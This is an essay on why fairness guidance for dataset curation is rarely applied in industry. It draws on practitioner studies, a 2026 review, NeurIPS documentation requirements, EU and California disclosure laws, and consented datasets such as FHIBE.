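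Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't remove the problem. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Lucy and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on web pages whose authors had described themselves. They found that some filters selected for topic more than quality, and that language detectors could miss English from certain parts of the world.

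A curator can catch much of this in advance by running a filter on text from several dialects and reading a sample of what it would remove. This takes little work compared with building the dataset, so the damage to C4 was partly due to a failure to check. But checking doesn't solve every case. Several practitioners told Andrus and colleagues about hate speech classifiers that flag any text with the N-word, regardless of whether the writer is Black. Distinguishing an insult from a conversation between friends may require knowing who is speaking, which could mean guessing people's race.

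### Whether talk of bias hides questions of power

All these conflicts begin after somebody has decided to build a system and set its budget. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Miceli, Posada and Yang want researchers to examine those decisions. They argue that research on "bias" treats a social problem as a flaw in the data that a team can find and remove, which draws attention away from historical inequality, the working conditions of the people who produce the data, and whose view of the world the categories express. "Studying up" is a term from anthropology for studying people who hold power instead of those who lack it.

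In the example of the insulting phrase, a researcher interested in bias might ask whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. Miceli, Posada and Yang would also ask who wrote the annotators' instructions, who can reject their work, and whether they can risk disagreeing with a client. They want dataset documentation to cover these questions as well.

If they are right, calling some of these trade-offs technical dilemmas is misleading, because it hides the fact that people chose them. A company that says it can't have both scale and consent has already decided that the product matters more than consent. The team that could afford 45,000 images but not 180,000 had a budget that someone else set, perhaps after spending far more on computing.

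Data on groups can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Andrus and colleagues recall a debate about collecting racial data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Opponents argued that unless governments committed to reversing health inequalities, the figures would mostly encourage people to blame disadvantaged communities for being ill.

Defenders of measurement can accept most of this and still want the numbers. The test of commercial gender classifiers used crude categories, sorting people into two genders and into lighter and darker skin, but it exposed failures that an average error rate would have hidden. Without such a test, a woman whom the software kept misclassifying could not have shown that it was failing thousands of others like her.

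People who build AI also take numbers seriously. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists and found that some ethics practices had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and quantification, while those based on lived experience had not. This is a practical reason to measure harm. It also supports the critics, because it suggests that companies may ignore a well-founded complaint until someone quantifies it, and the smallest groups are the hardest to count.

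Measuring a disparity can lead to remedies that aren't purely technical. A healthcare team in the study by Andrus and colleagues noticed that its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team could have adjusted the model until the gap disappeared, but it looked for a cause and found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection. If someone had deleted the language field to prevent discrimination, the team might never have looked. The team could also report its findings to people with the authority to act on them, which many of the other practitioners in the study could not do.

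## Whether the gap is narrowing

The four explanations imply different trends since 2019. If people ignore fairness guidance because it fits their work badly, they should follow more of it as templates and toolkits improve. If employers reward other work, practitioners could learn a lot about fairness without putting much more of it into practice. Divided control should become a bigger problem as companies build on each other's models and data. Conflicts between fairness requirements should remain whatever else changes.

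*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, the August 2026 review of 161 studies, provides the broadest evidence on what has changed. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

### How the review worked

The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases by keyword, checked the first 300 results of each search in databases for other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The papers on their final list date from 2019 to August 2025.

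The review included only peer-reviewed papers that studied people, for example through interviews or surveys, and only if at least some of those people worked on AI in industry. It excluded papers that only introduced a tool, and papers that covered only academics, crowdworkers or government developers. The review therefore covers companies well but includes little about university researchers, who were most of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed.

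Two of the reviewers recorded each paper's methods and findings, and the whole team helped group the findings into themes. The evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers, because most papers relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers involved observing and questioning people as they worked, and controlled experiments were even rarer.

### The case for progress

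Researchers who studied practitioners between 2019 and 2022 often met developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their jobs, including some who believed their work raised no fairness issues. In papers since 2023, even people with no formal role in responsible AI can usually explain why it matters, and many know their company has guidelines.

Companies have created fairness jobs for specialist engineers, designers, ethicists and policy analysts. In the early papers, developers found bias by accident or discussed it in "water cooler conversations". Practitioners in later papers more often describe an established procedure for fairness testing, and some teams look for bias in training data while they are still deciding what to build.

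Documentation and toolkits show a similar change. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation, which gives them a reason to spend time on it. Participants in early studies had often never heard of fairness toolkits until a researcher showed them one, whereas many participants in later studies were already using and adapting them.

The review gives no yearly percentages for any of these changes. Percentages are needed because 107 of the 161 papers came out in 2023 or later, so almost any practice would appear in more papers from those years than from earlier ones, even if it had become no more common.

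Much of the progress also concerns models instead of datasets. The best examples of structured documentation describe what models produce. The reviewers mention datasheets in a single sentence, along with similar documents for models and whole systems. None of the five papers they cite there seems, from its title, to be mainly about datasets.

The reviewers describe a recent shift toward better treatment of annotators, but their examples come from papers dated 2020 to 2022. In these examples, some practitioners have written guidelines on annotators' pay, and some teams have changed pay or offered mental health support. The reviewers also cite two of these papers, including the study of data cascades by Sambasivan and colleagues, as evidence of how badly companies treated annotators in the early years. The only later paper they cite for the shift is *A hunt for the Snark*, whose participants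 rarely planned annotation with diversity in mind.

### Checking the comparisons over time

Most of the case for progress compares different studies of different people. Two papers come closer to a direct comparison.

In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) repeated the survey of practitioners that Holstein and colleagues published in 2019. The last three rows of the table cover only people whose earlier answers made the question relevant, at least in the 2019 survey.

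| | 2019 survey | Oldfield's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 267 | 21 |
| Give fairness a high priority | 21% | 45% |
| Do not prioritise fairness at all | 36% | 10% |
| Have metrics for monitoring fairness | About 30% | About 30% |
| Consider fairness when collecting or curating data | 58% | Fewer |
| Want tools to help developers and data collectors communicate | 52% | 60% |

The seemingly large rise in priority depends on about nine people, 45% of Oldfield's 21 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would leave the true share anywhere from about 24% to 66%, and this sample wasn't random. Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people through social media, mailing lists and professional networks. Half of those who replied worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, while the 2019 survey reached many more people at very large companies. Oldfield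 did no statistical tests.

Some practitioners refused to take the survey because their answers might embarrass their employers, so the results could have made practice look better than it was. However, some of them answered similar questions in a second survey with a more general title, and the answers on fairness in that survey were, if anything, more positive.

Half of the survey's respondents said they had only recently begun to prioritise fairness, which is a sign of change that doesn't depend on the comparison with 2019. But a team can give fairness a higher priority without changing what it does, and the answers about practice are less encouraging. The share with metrics for monitoring fairness hadn't changed. More of Oldfield's respondents had some control over data collection, but fewer considered fairness at that stage.

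The reviewers quote Oldfield as seeing "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness", but Oldfield wrote only that the figures "could indicate" such a move. Oldfield added that companies mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, which is a little harsh on the respondents, because 60% also mentioned ethical responsibility and 95% wanted to improve their products. Oldfield concluded overall that "very little has changed". The title of Oldfield's 2023 post for a general audience, *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening*, is more pessimistic, but 21 responses can't establish that the gap is widening either.

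The survey also can't support the reviewers' view that most of the improvement came from 2023 onwards, because Oldfield submitted the paper in September 2022. The same delay between research and publication affects other papers, including the toolkit study by Balayn and colleagues.

The second comparison is better designed. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) drew on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. The reviewers say the second round returned to the same 26 practitioners, a number that matches neither total but may refer to the people who took part both times. According to the reviewers, these practitioners thought people in AI had come to take ethics more seriously.

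Returning to the same developers rules out a new set of volunteers as the explanation for the change. But they had also gained three years' experience and perhaps more senior jobs, so they may have been hearing more discussions about ethics. They also described attitudes to AI ethics in general, which isn't evidence that anyone collected data differently.

### The case against progress

More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise. More than 100 report that policies, guidelines or tools are too abstract to apply.

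Papers from before 2023 can't account for these totals alone, since they make up only 54 of the 161. Even if all 54 reported low priority, at least 67 of the 107 later papers (63%) must have reported it too. By the same calculation, at least 47 later papers (44%) reported that guidance and tools are too abstract.

These figures are minimums, so they show that the problems persist but not whether they have become rarer. The share of papers reporting low priority could have risen or could have fallen from 100% to 63%. Each paper also counts once, whether two or twenty of its participants complained.

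The reviewers find that responsible AI tools and processes still focus on model outputs. They cite repeated calls for better support for annotating data, exploring it before training, and recording why a team chose one dataset over another. Annotators often lack the training to recognise a fairness problem. Those who do notice one have few ways to tell the AI team that its instructions are biased.

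Researchers have been slow to fill these gaps. Many papers call for guidance suited to particular kinds of work, but only 19 of the 161 propose something designed for a specific application, field or stage of development. Small companies are further behind than large ones, because a startup worried about its survival is less likely to have anyone whose job includes checking for bias.

### How both can be true

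Suppose a company with 200 engineers hires its first three fairness specialists. The specialists write a testing procedure, and everyone hears about it at a staff meeting. An interviewer will find more awareness, new roles and a formal process, but the specialists will also say, correctly, that three people can't test everything 200 engineers build.

The review includes a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. The executives broadly agreed that their companies had policies on responsible AI, but the companies still struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

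A rise in reported obstacles may be partly a sign of progress, because more teams are trying to apply the guidance. A team has no reason to notice that it lacks demographic data until it starts comparing groups, at which point it can report the missing data to researchers as an obstacle.

How researchers recruit participants could also make progress look greater than it is. In a hypothetical industry, 90% of fairness specialists routinely test for bias, but only 10% of other practitioners do. Over five years, specialists grow from 2% to 6% of the workforce.

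| | Five years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the workforce | 2% | 6% |
| Practitioners who test routinely | 12% | 15% |
| Specialists in a study of 20 people | 0 | 10 |
| Participants who test routinely | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |

The early study includes no specialists because there are hardly any to recruit. The later one includes many because they now have job titles that a researcher can search for, and they are keen to talk about fairness. As a result, the share of practitioners who test routinely seems to rise from 10% to 50%, when the actual rise is from 12% to 15%.

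The way studies chose their participants may have affected the review. The reviewers cite Smith and colleagues as evidence that practitioners now have established ways of testing for fairness, but that study interviewed only fairness experts. They cite the survey by Voria and colleagues as evidence that testing has become a habit for some developers, but it gave priority to people who already knew about fairness toolkits and questioned them only once. By contrast, *Practitioner Insights* recruited people without mentioning fairness, and most of them left it out when they weighed competing goals.

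Studies that recruit specialists could also exaggerate the obstacles, since specialists know best what their companies fail to do. The safest conclusion is that companies have more people, policies and tools for fairness than in 2019. It is unclear how much more fairness work they do, especially when they build datasets.

### What the changes suggest about the explanations

Toolkits seem to have spread even though practitioners kept finding them hard to understand and too general. Poor fit therefore can't be the only reason people didn't use them, although it may still limit what the toolkits achieve. Awareness has also grown, but most of the recent papers still report that fairness has a low priority, which is roughly what the explanation based on rewards predicts.

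That explanation also helps account for where companies have done more. Four papers in the review compare how important practitioners consider different principles, and privacy ranks first in all four. Fairness ranks high in two and lower in the other two. Privacy also has the longest-established legal backing, and European practitioners often said that data protection law had introduced them to responsible AI. In other studies, teams got more support for making their models' decisions understandable once customers had asked for it.

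None of this evidence establishes a cause, because laws, tools and public attention all changed during the same years. Poor fit may also be a bigger problem for curators, who get the least help from toolkits.

### Whether progress reaches data for generative AI

Most of the papers in the review are about systems that predict or classify, such as a model that approves loans. The reviewers doubt that all the findings apply to generative AI. The bank in the earlier example could compare approval rates between two groups, but a chatbot can give millions of different answers, and it may be unclear which groups an answer affects. Practitioners in several recent studies struggled to say what a fair output would be.

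The data is also harder to examine. A developer that builds on someone else's language model usually can't see the training data, and the company that trained the model may not have access to the data that would show how the developer's product treats different users.

For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten colleagues at Google for about half an hour each. The interviewees worked with text data for developing language models or built tools for handling it. All ten named data quality as a major challenge, but they didn't agree on what it was or how to measure it. One said that people simply disagree and that "there's no objective".

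All ten checked data by looking through examples in a spreadsheet. One said, "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle." Spreadsheets are easy to share with lawyers and managers, so this is a sensible way to start. But if 1% of the texts came from speakers of a minority dialect, a reader of ten random examples would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

Model developers said they didn't examine training data unless the model did something surprising, because they assumed the data team had fixed any problems. Another participant said that different teams add their own subsets to the training data and that "nobody really reviews it because you can't". This account supports the view that no one role controls the dataset and shows that the problem can exist inside a single, very well-funded company.

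Fairness is a minor topic in this study. Qian and colleagues list looking for bias among the tasks these practitioners may do, and one participant had moved into evaluating safety and fairness as outsiders paid more attention to the models. The findings don't cover consent, annotators' pay or which groups the data represents. The interviewers asked about tools and difficulties in general, so participants may have had views on fairness that they didn't get a chance to share. Still, a team that can't agree on what makes data good will struggle to decide whether data that leaves some people out is good enough.

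### When language models help to curate the data

*The Evolution of LLM Adoption in Industry Data Curation Practices* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces how language models became part of data work at Google. It combines the same ten interviews with a 2023 survey of 84 employees and a 2024 study in which 12 people tried two prototype tools. In the survey, 61% said they rarely or never used language models for development work, but Google was restricting generative AI use at the time, so the figure is weak evidence about later practice.

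By 2024, practitioners were describing several grades of data. A "golden" dataset comes from experts in the subject. A "silver" dataset has labels that mostly come from a language model, so it is cheaper to produce. Testing whether a model labels data as well as people do requires data more reliable than both, so groups of experts build smaller "super golden" datasets and check them with particular care.

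These grades could help or harm fairness. Teams that save money on routine labels could spend it on a varied group of people to judge the difficult cases. Some interviewed practitioners said they were prioritizing diverse annotators, though their stated aim was more accurate and reliable labels. But the experts who define quality differ mainly in their expertise, such as safety, engineering or a particular subject, and a team can cover all of these without including anyone who speaks the dialect in the data.

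Silver labels also change what there is to document. When a model replaces annotators, a datasheet's question about annotators' pay no longer applies. But the model learned from text and labels that other people produced, and the team using it may know nothing about who those people were or how they were treated. If the team keeps only one model label per item, it also loses the disagreement that several annotators might have recorded.

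Qian and colleagues found that practitioners were starting to ask a model for a summary of a dataset and look at individual examples only where necessary. This lets one person survey far more text than a spreadsheet does. A summary might reveal a neglected group that ten random examples would miss, or it might leave that group out because it is small. The researchers studied efficiency and changes in working habits, so their results don't show which is more likely. The 12 people in the last study were also trying prototypes and imagining future uses, which is weaker evidence than watching them build a dataset their team needed.

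### What data quality meant in 2026

The most recent interviews, with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, took place between April and June 2026 and are reported in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026). Nine of the 16 worked on vehicles or other safety-critical systems, and only a few worked on foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for their own products. Fairness between groups is absent from the main findings, but this doesn't prove that participants ignored it, because the questions were about data quality and trust.

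Participants cared whether data was representative, by which they meant that it should cover the situations in which a system has to behave safely. One had studied crash data from vehicles. The most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records them, so a team could examine 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10%, which the participant estimated include 95% of fatal accidents. A dataset of people can have the same weakness if the people a system harms most are also the hardest to record. But a team could cover every road and type of weather without checking whether its system detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians.

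One engineer's team had too many labels for people to check, so it trained a model on them and looked for examples where the model's answer was furthest from the label. The team treated these as probable annotation errors and corrected them before the next round of training. This can find mistakes that people would not have had time to look for, but it misses mistakes that the model has learned from the labels. It could also flag unusual data that is labelled correctly. If the dictation company used this method, a model trained mostly on standard English might flag a correct transcript of "he be working".

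One participant doubted the value of synthetic data, as had the curators who spoke to Zhao and colleagues, because examples generated from a few real ones tend to resemble those few. Others had found it useful. One trusted computer-generated distances more than outdoor measurements, and another created dangerous scenarios that cameras rarely capture. These practitioners already knew what their data lacked, whereas a curator often doesn't know what is missing about a neglected group.

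The clearest sign of stricter practice came from a participant who worked on foundation models and said the team accepted only data with a suitable licence or contract. That is more careful than scraping whatever is available, though a licence still isn't consent. The same participant thought it impossible to know which data was legal in such a large collection.

Another participant pointed out that deleting someone's record doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. If a developer fits a line to a set of points and then deletes one person's point, the line stays where it was and still predicts something about that person. The right to withdraw consent, one of the most demanding items in the guidance, is therefore much harder to honour after training than before.

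As in earlier studies, participants also said that separate teams handled sources, models and checks, but nobody was responsible for tracing a fault from one to the next. Gopinath and colleagues report this even in organisations with mature AI development practices, so experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

New kinds of data are adding to the problem. Three participants discussed in depth the memory of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and store information for later use. One had seen a coding agent behave strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory. The participants' organisations had no role responsible for agent memory. A curator can complete a datasheet before releasing a dataset, but an agent's memory keeps changing after release, so someone would have to keep checking what it had stored about people.

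## Which remedies have been shown to work

A remedy that works can also show what the obstacle was, because a different change should help under each of the four explanations.

| Explanation | What should help | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and tools don't fit the work | A better template, checklist or program | Deadlines and promotions |
| Employers and research fields reward other work | Credit for good data, or a penalty for neglecting it | The tools |
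| No one role controls the dataset | A procedure shared by everyone who shapes the data | Each person's goals |
| The demands of fairness conflict | Money and better methods, but only up to a point | The need to choose |

Remedies rarely fit a single category, because an organisation that introduces a rule often supplies a tool for following it. They can also succeed only partly. An engineer may notice a problem and do nothing, or act without changing the dataset, and even a better dataset may not improve the product. Controlled experiments are rare in this field, and the best one on datasheets measured only what people noticed.

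### What engineers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people see ethical problems in unfamiliar training data. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were learning to. Each received 171 photographs and a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops for software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd had selected the photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people.

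Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well. It disclosed that the pictures came from a website with mostly white, male users, and that the people pictured may not have agreed to publication. Participants spent about 25 minutes planning the project while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

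| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet seems to have helped, but the groups are small. Even if the same 11 people would have spoken up while working whichever group they were in, random assignment would have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

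The recordings make the effect more believable. Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. After dismissing several of its answers as irrelevant, one participant read that nobody had analysed the project's impact on the people pictured and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Boyd acknowledges that the datasheet may only have signalled that it was appropriate to mention ethics, but that signal would be useful at work too.

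Ten of the 11 participants read at least part of the datasheet without encouragement, although its length put three off at first. The participant who didn't read it was the only one who never raised an issue.

Participants who noticed a problem did not necessarily know how to solve it. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One looked for a way to do it, and the other dropped the idea because people's features differ as well as their skin. Many worried about privacy or consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. All four who considered looking for a different dataset had a datasheet, so the datasheet may have given them the confidence to reject the data.

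These results support the prediction that better tools help even when incentives stay the same. But nearly everyone could name an issue once Boyd asked, so a simple question might achieve much of what the datasheet did. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people may learn to answer "no" to a routine question. Several practitioners who filled in datasheets for Heger and colleagues answered "no" when asked about unsuitable uses. Nobody seems to have tested asking at irregular intervals.

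Boyd's experiment shows what readers can gain from a datasheet that discloses a dataset's problems, though the Turin study found that few popular dataset pages disclose so much. The experiment is weaker evidence about curators. Participants read a datasheet that someone else had written, so the results can't show whether writing one leads a curator to collect different photographs.

### What teams do with a checklist

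Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt a fairness checklist to their own projects. An earlier group of practitioners had helped design the checklist, and only three of the 13 had already used it. In interviews of about an hour, participants edited the list, sketched how their team would use it and explained their choices.

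Adapting the checklist took more work than its designers described. A team in health care would have to add rules on patients' records. Someone would have to turn each item into a task, assign it and set a deadline. One participant loved an item about who gains or loses power from a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

The work also had benefits. One data science manager's team met at the start of each project to discuss the checklist. If someone later asked why a model's data included race or gender, the team could point to its earlier decision that it needed them to measure disparities.

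But the procedure didn't give anyone authority. Participants were unsure who should maintain the checklist, who could approve a completed item, and who could stop a project after a bad result. The same manager thought the checklist was useful for people acting in good faith but didn't know how to make a company act that way.

Adapting guidance can also remove something the next project needs. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that changed a dataset documentation template to suit one dataset, then used the changed version for another that seemed similar. The changed template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. Similarly, a team that photographs only adults might delete the questions about children's consent, then pass the shorter form to colleagues who are photographing pupils at a school.

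The study relies on what participants remembered or expected, not on a comparison of finished systems. It therefore supports the claim that adapting a checklist can help colleagues understand each other, but whether their products or datasets become fairer remains untested.

### What authors do when a conference requires it

A leading conference can reward or punish academic curators directly, because publishing there helps them get jobs. In 2021, NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and required authors to document each dataset and its intended uses. It recommended datasheets and similar templates but let authors choose which to use. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), which introduces images for testing whether vision systems notice unexpected objects, reproduces these requirements and includes a complete datasheet in an appendix to address them.

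*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the track's first three years with papers in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets.

| Subject covered in the paper | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where the data applies | 65% | 8% |
| Social concerns | 58% | 12% |
| Context of the speech, for language datasets | 72% | 17% |

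The rule may explain only part of these large differences. Authors who submit to a machine learning conference expect readers to train models on their data, while a scientist who publishes measurements in a journal may not have thought of that use. Even at NeurIPS, about four papers in ten left out social concerns.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) calls NeurIPS's policies significant progress but objects that they still mostly ask authors to describe their data. In 2025, the conference began requiring a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The basic file covers the dataset's name, licence, files and fields.

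In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) retrieved such a file for 426 of the 497 papers accepted that year, or 86%. Nearly all the other papers had no public link to a dataset. By comparison, only 31% of the datasets on Hugging Face in 2023 had any documentation in their dataset cards.

The 86% does not necessarily show that mandates work, because Hugging Face, Kaggle and other sites create the basic file automatically when someone uploads a dataset. Hundreds of thousands of datasets now have one, and NeurIPS never reviewed most of them. A good tool seems to be enough for facts that software can find by itself. Writing the file by hand takes only about 15 to 30 minutes anyway.

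Hospitals and companies often can't upload confidential data to a public site, so Al Attrach and colleagues built a program that creates the file on the data owner's computer. It described a hospital database of 886 million rows in about half a minute. The program can count a table's columns, but it can't determine whether patients agreed to be included, so it includes information on responsible AI only if the user supplies it.

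The 2026 rules are a better test of what a mandate can do. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced in May that every dataset submission must include this harder information. Authors have to complete eight fields:

- the data's limitations, including uses the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
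- personal or sensitive information
- intended uses, with evidence that the data measures what it is supposed to measure
- social impact
- whether any data is synthetic
- the datasets it came from
- how people or software collected, labelled and processed it

According to NeurIPS, leaving these fields out "may constitute grounds for rejection". Hosting sites don't yet fill them in, so authors have to do it themselves. The conference also provides an online editor, but it can't supply facts the authors never recorded.

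The conference's summary of the eight fields mentions neither consent nor pay. A team that scraped photographs could complete every field by describing the scraping, without disclosing that the people pictured had not given permission. The first automatic check is also easy to pass. A copy of the conference's checking tool, *Croissant Validator for NeurIPS*, tests whether the responsible AI fields are present, so a reviewer still has to judge whether an answer such as "no known biases" is believable.

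It is too early to know what the 2026 rules have changed. Simply comparing 2026 papers with 2025 papers would be misleading, because NeurIPS also broadened the track in 2026 to cover the study of evaluation as well as datasets. Researchers could compare the change at NeurIPS with the change at a similar conference without the new rules. If, for example, the share of papers that describe their data's limitations rose from 50% to 90% at NeurIPS and from 50% to 60% at the other conference, the rules might account for about 30 points of the 40-point rise at NeurIPS.

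Even that could overstate the effect. Some authors with poorly documented data might submit it elsewhere, which would improve the figures at NeurIPS without changing how anyone works.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Most industrial datasets are never submitted to a conference, but some are now subject to legal requirements. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow a European Commission template that covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data.

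This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, including through fines.

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Their data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and providers must examine it for biases that could harm people. The technical documentation must cover where the data came from and how it was selected and labelled. The Act even uses the word "datasheets". But this documentation is for regulators, not the public, and the recent amendment delayed these duties until at least December 2027.

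Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law has no penalty of its own, so it is a weaker incentive than the threat of losing a publication or paying a European fine.

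Neither kind of public summary has to include annotators' pay or whether the people in the data consented. The European summary is meant partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A photographer might use it to find out that a company scraped a particular website, but a woman in one of the photographs would learn little from it about how the company treated her.

An outsider can easily check whether a company has posted a summary, but can't check whether the summary is accurate without seeing the data. The laws are also too new for anyone to know whether disclosure changes what companies collect. They could have an effect even before any company is fined, since a manager may refuse to buy data from an embarrassing source if the company has to name it. But a company could also describe its sources as vaguely as the law allows.

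Hutiri and colleagues note that no global standard specifies what dataset documentation must include. A company that operates in two jurisdictions with different rules therefore has to write documentation that meets both sets of requirements, and neither set fully lists what a fair dataset needs.

### Datasets built with more money and local experts

The strongest evidence that curators can follow demanding guidance is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which largely follows it. Sony AI published the dataset in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people pictured gave informed consent, described their own characteristics and can withdraw their pictures later. Sony AI set minimum pay at the local minimum wage, which is lower than the standard that Andrews and colleagues, also at Sony AI, had proposed in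 their guidance.

Some vision models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and Sony AI used FHIBE to trace part of this gap to greater variety in their hairstyles. Developers who know this can collect pictures of more hairstyles instead of guessing at the cause from error rates alone.

The project can't show which change mattered most. The team had money, a mandate from its employer and years of experience, and its members had helped write the guidance. A doctoral student with the same guidance but none of these advantages would probably produce something much smaller.

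FHIBE is small for some purposes, with an average of about 24 people per country or territory. If a system failed on 10% of people, a sample of 24 would measure that rate only to within about 12 percentage points. The dataset can therefore show broad patterns, but not how well a system works in most individual countries.

FHIBE is an even less practical model for training data. LAION-400M has nearly 39,000 times as many images. At a hypothetical $10 for each consented photograph, a replacement of the same size would cost $4 billion, if enough people agreed to take part. FHIBE's terms also allow developers to use it only for measuring and reducing bias, not for general training. Money has made consent possible for testing, but consent still conflicts with scale in training, as the fourth explanation predicts.

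*Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a Google pilot with Makerere University in Uganda and researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. Nurses, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other local experts wrote questions likely to draw harmful or false answers from a language model. The project trained 259 people, and 155 of them produced 8,091 questions in seven languages.

The local researchers helped choose the subjects and suitable rewards, such as payment, certificates and credit as authors. Contributors wrote and labelled the questions themselves, so the person who understood a question could decide what it was about. They used a phone app that gave them feedback and warned them about near-duplicates. One question was whether brushing with charcoal prevents chronic disease, a belief that its writer had come across in Uganda and that an engineer elsewhere would be unlikely to think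 of testing.

But the project ran into problems that local knowledge couldn't solve. Experienced professionals were too busy, so the team recruited younger ones, and the quality of the questions fell slightly. Some participants in Uganda feared repercussions if they wrote about sexual orientation, so a dataset of local concerns may leave out the ones that are dangerous to mention. More than 60% of the questions were in English. The team also found it hard to check questions in Luganda and Igbo, partly because few digital dictionaries and language tools exist.

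Many participants would have been more comfortable speaking than typing. Recordings might have produced more natural questions, but a voice can identify the speaker, and the team had designed the app to avoid collecting personal information. Here too, a project backed by a large company improved its mix of participants but still had to choose between fuller data and privacy.

FHIBE and Amplify are for testing models. They are good evidence that an organisation can get consent from thousands of people, or expert contributions from hundreds, if it pays for the work. They don't show that ordinary product teams will do the same.

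### Whether the people affected are better off

None of these projects followed the people a fairer dataset is supposed to help. Boyd's jewellery shops were fictional, and the conference counts cover papers and files. Developers can use FHIBE to find out that a model fails some people, but those people benefit only if a developer fixes the model and releases the new version.

The dictation company could measure the whole effect fairly cheaply. It could record 200 dialect speakers, retrain its software on some of the recordings and test the old and new versions on the rest. If the error rate for new dialect speakers fell from 24% to 12%, the company could check whether customers who speak the dialect spent less time correcting messages. It could also ask the people it recorded whether they understood the consent form and thought the pay was fair.

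Many proposed remedies have even less evidence behind them. Nobody seems to have tested whether curators build fairer datasets when they register their plans before collection, when their employers count fairness work in promotions, or when someone on the team can stop a release. Ratings that compare vendors on how openly they report annotators' pay also seem untested. A conference could test registration without much expense by inviting a random half of interested teams to submit a plan before collection, then comparing the two groups' datasets.
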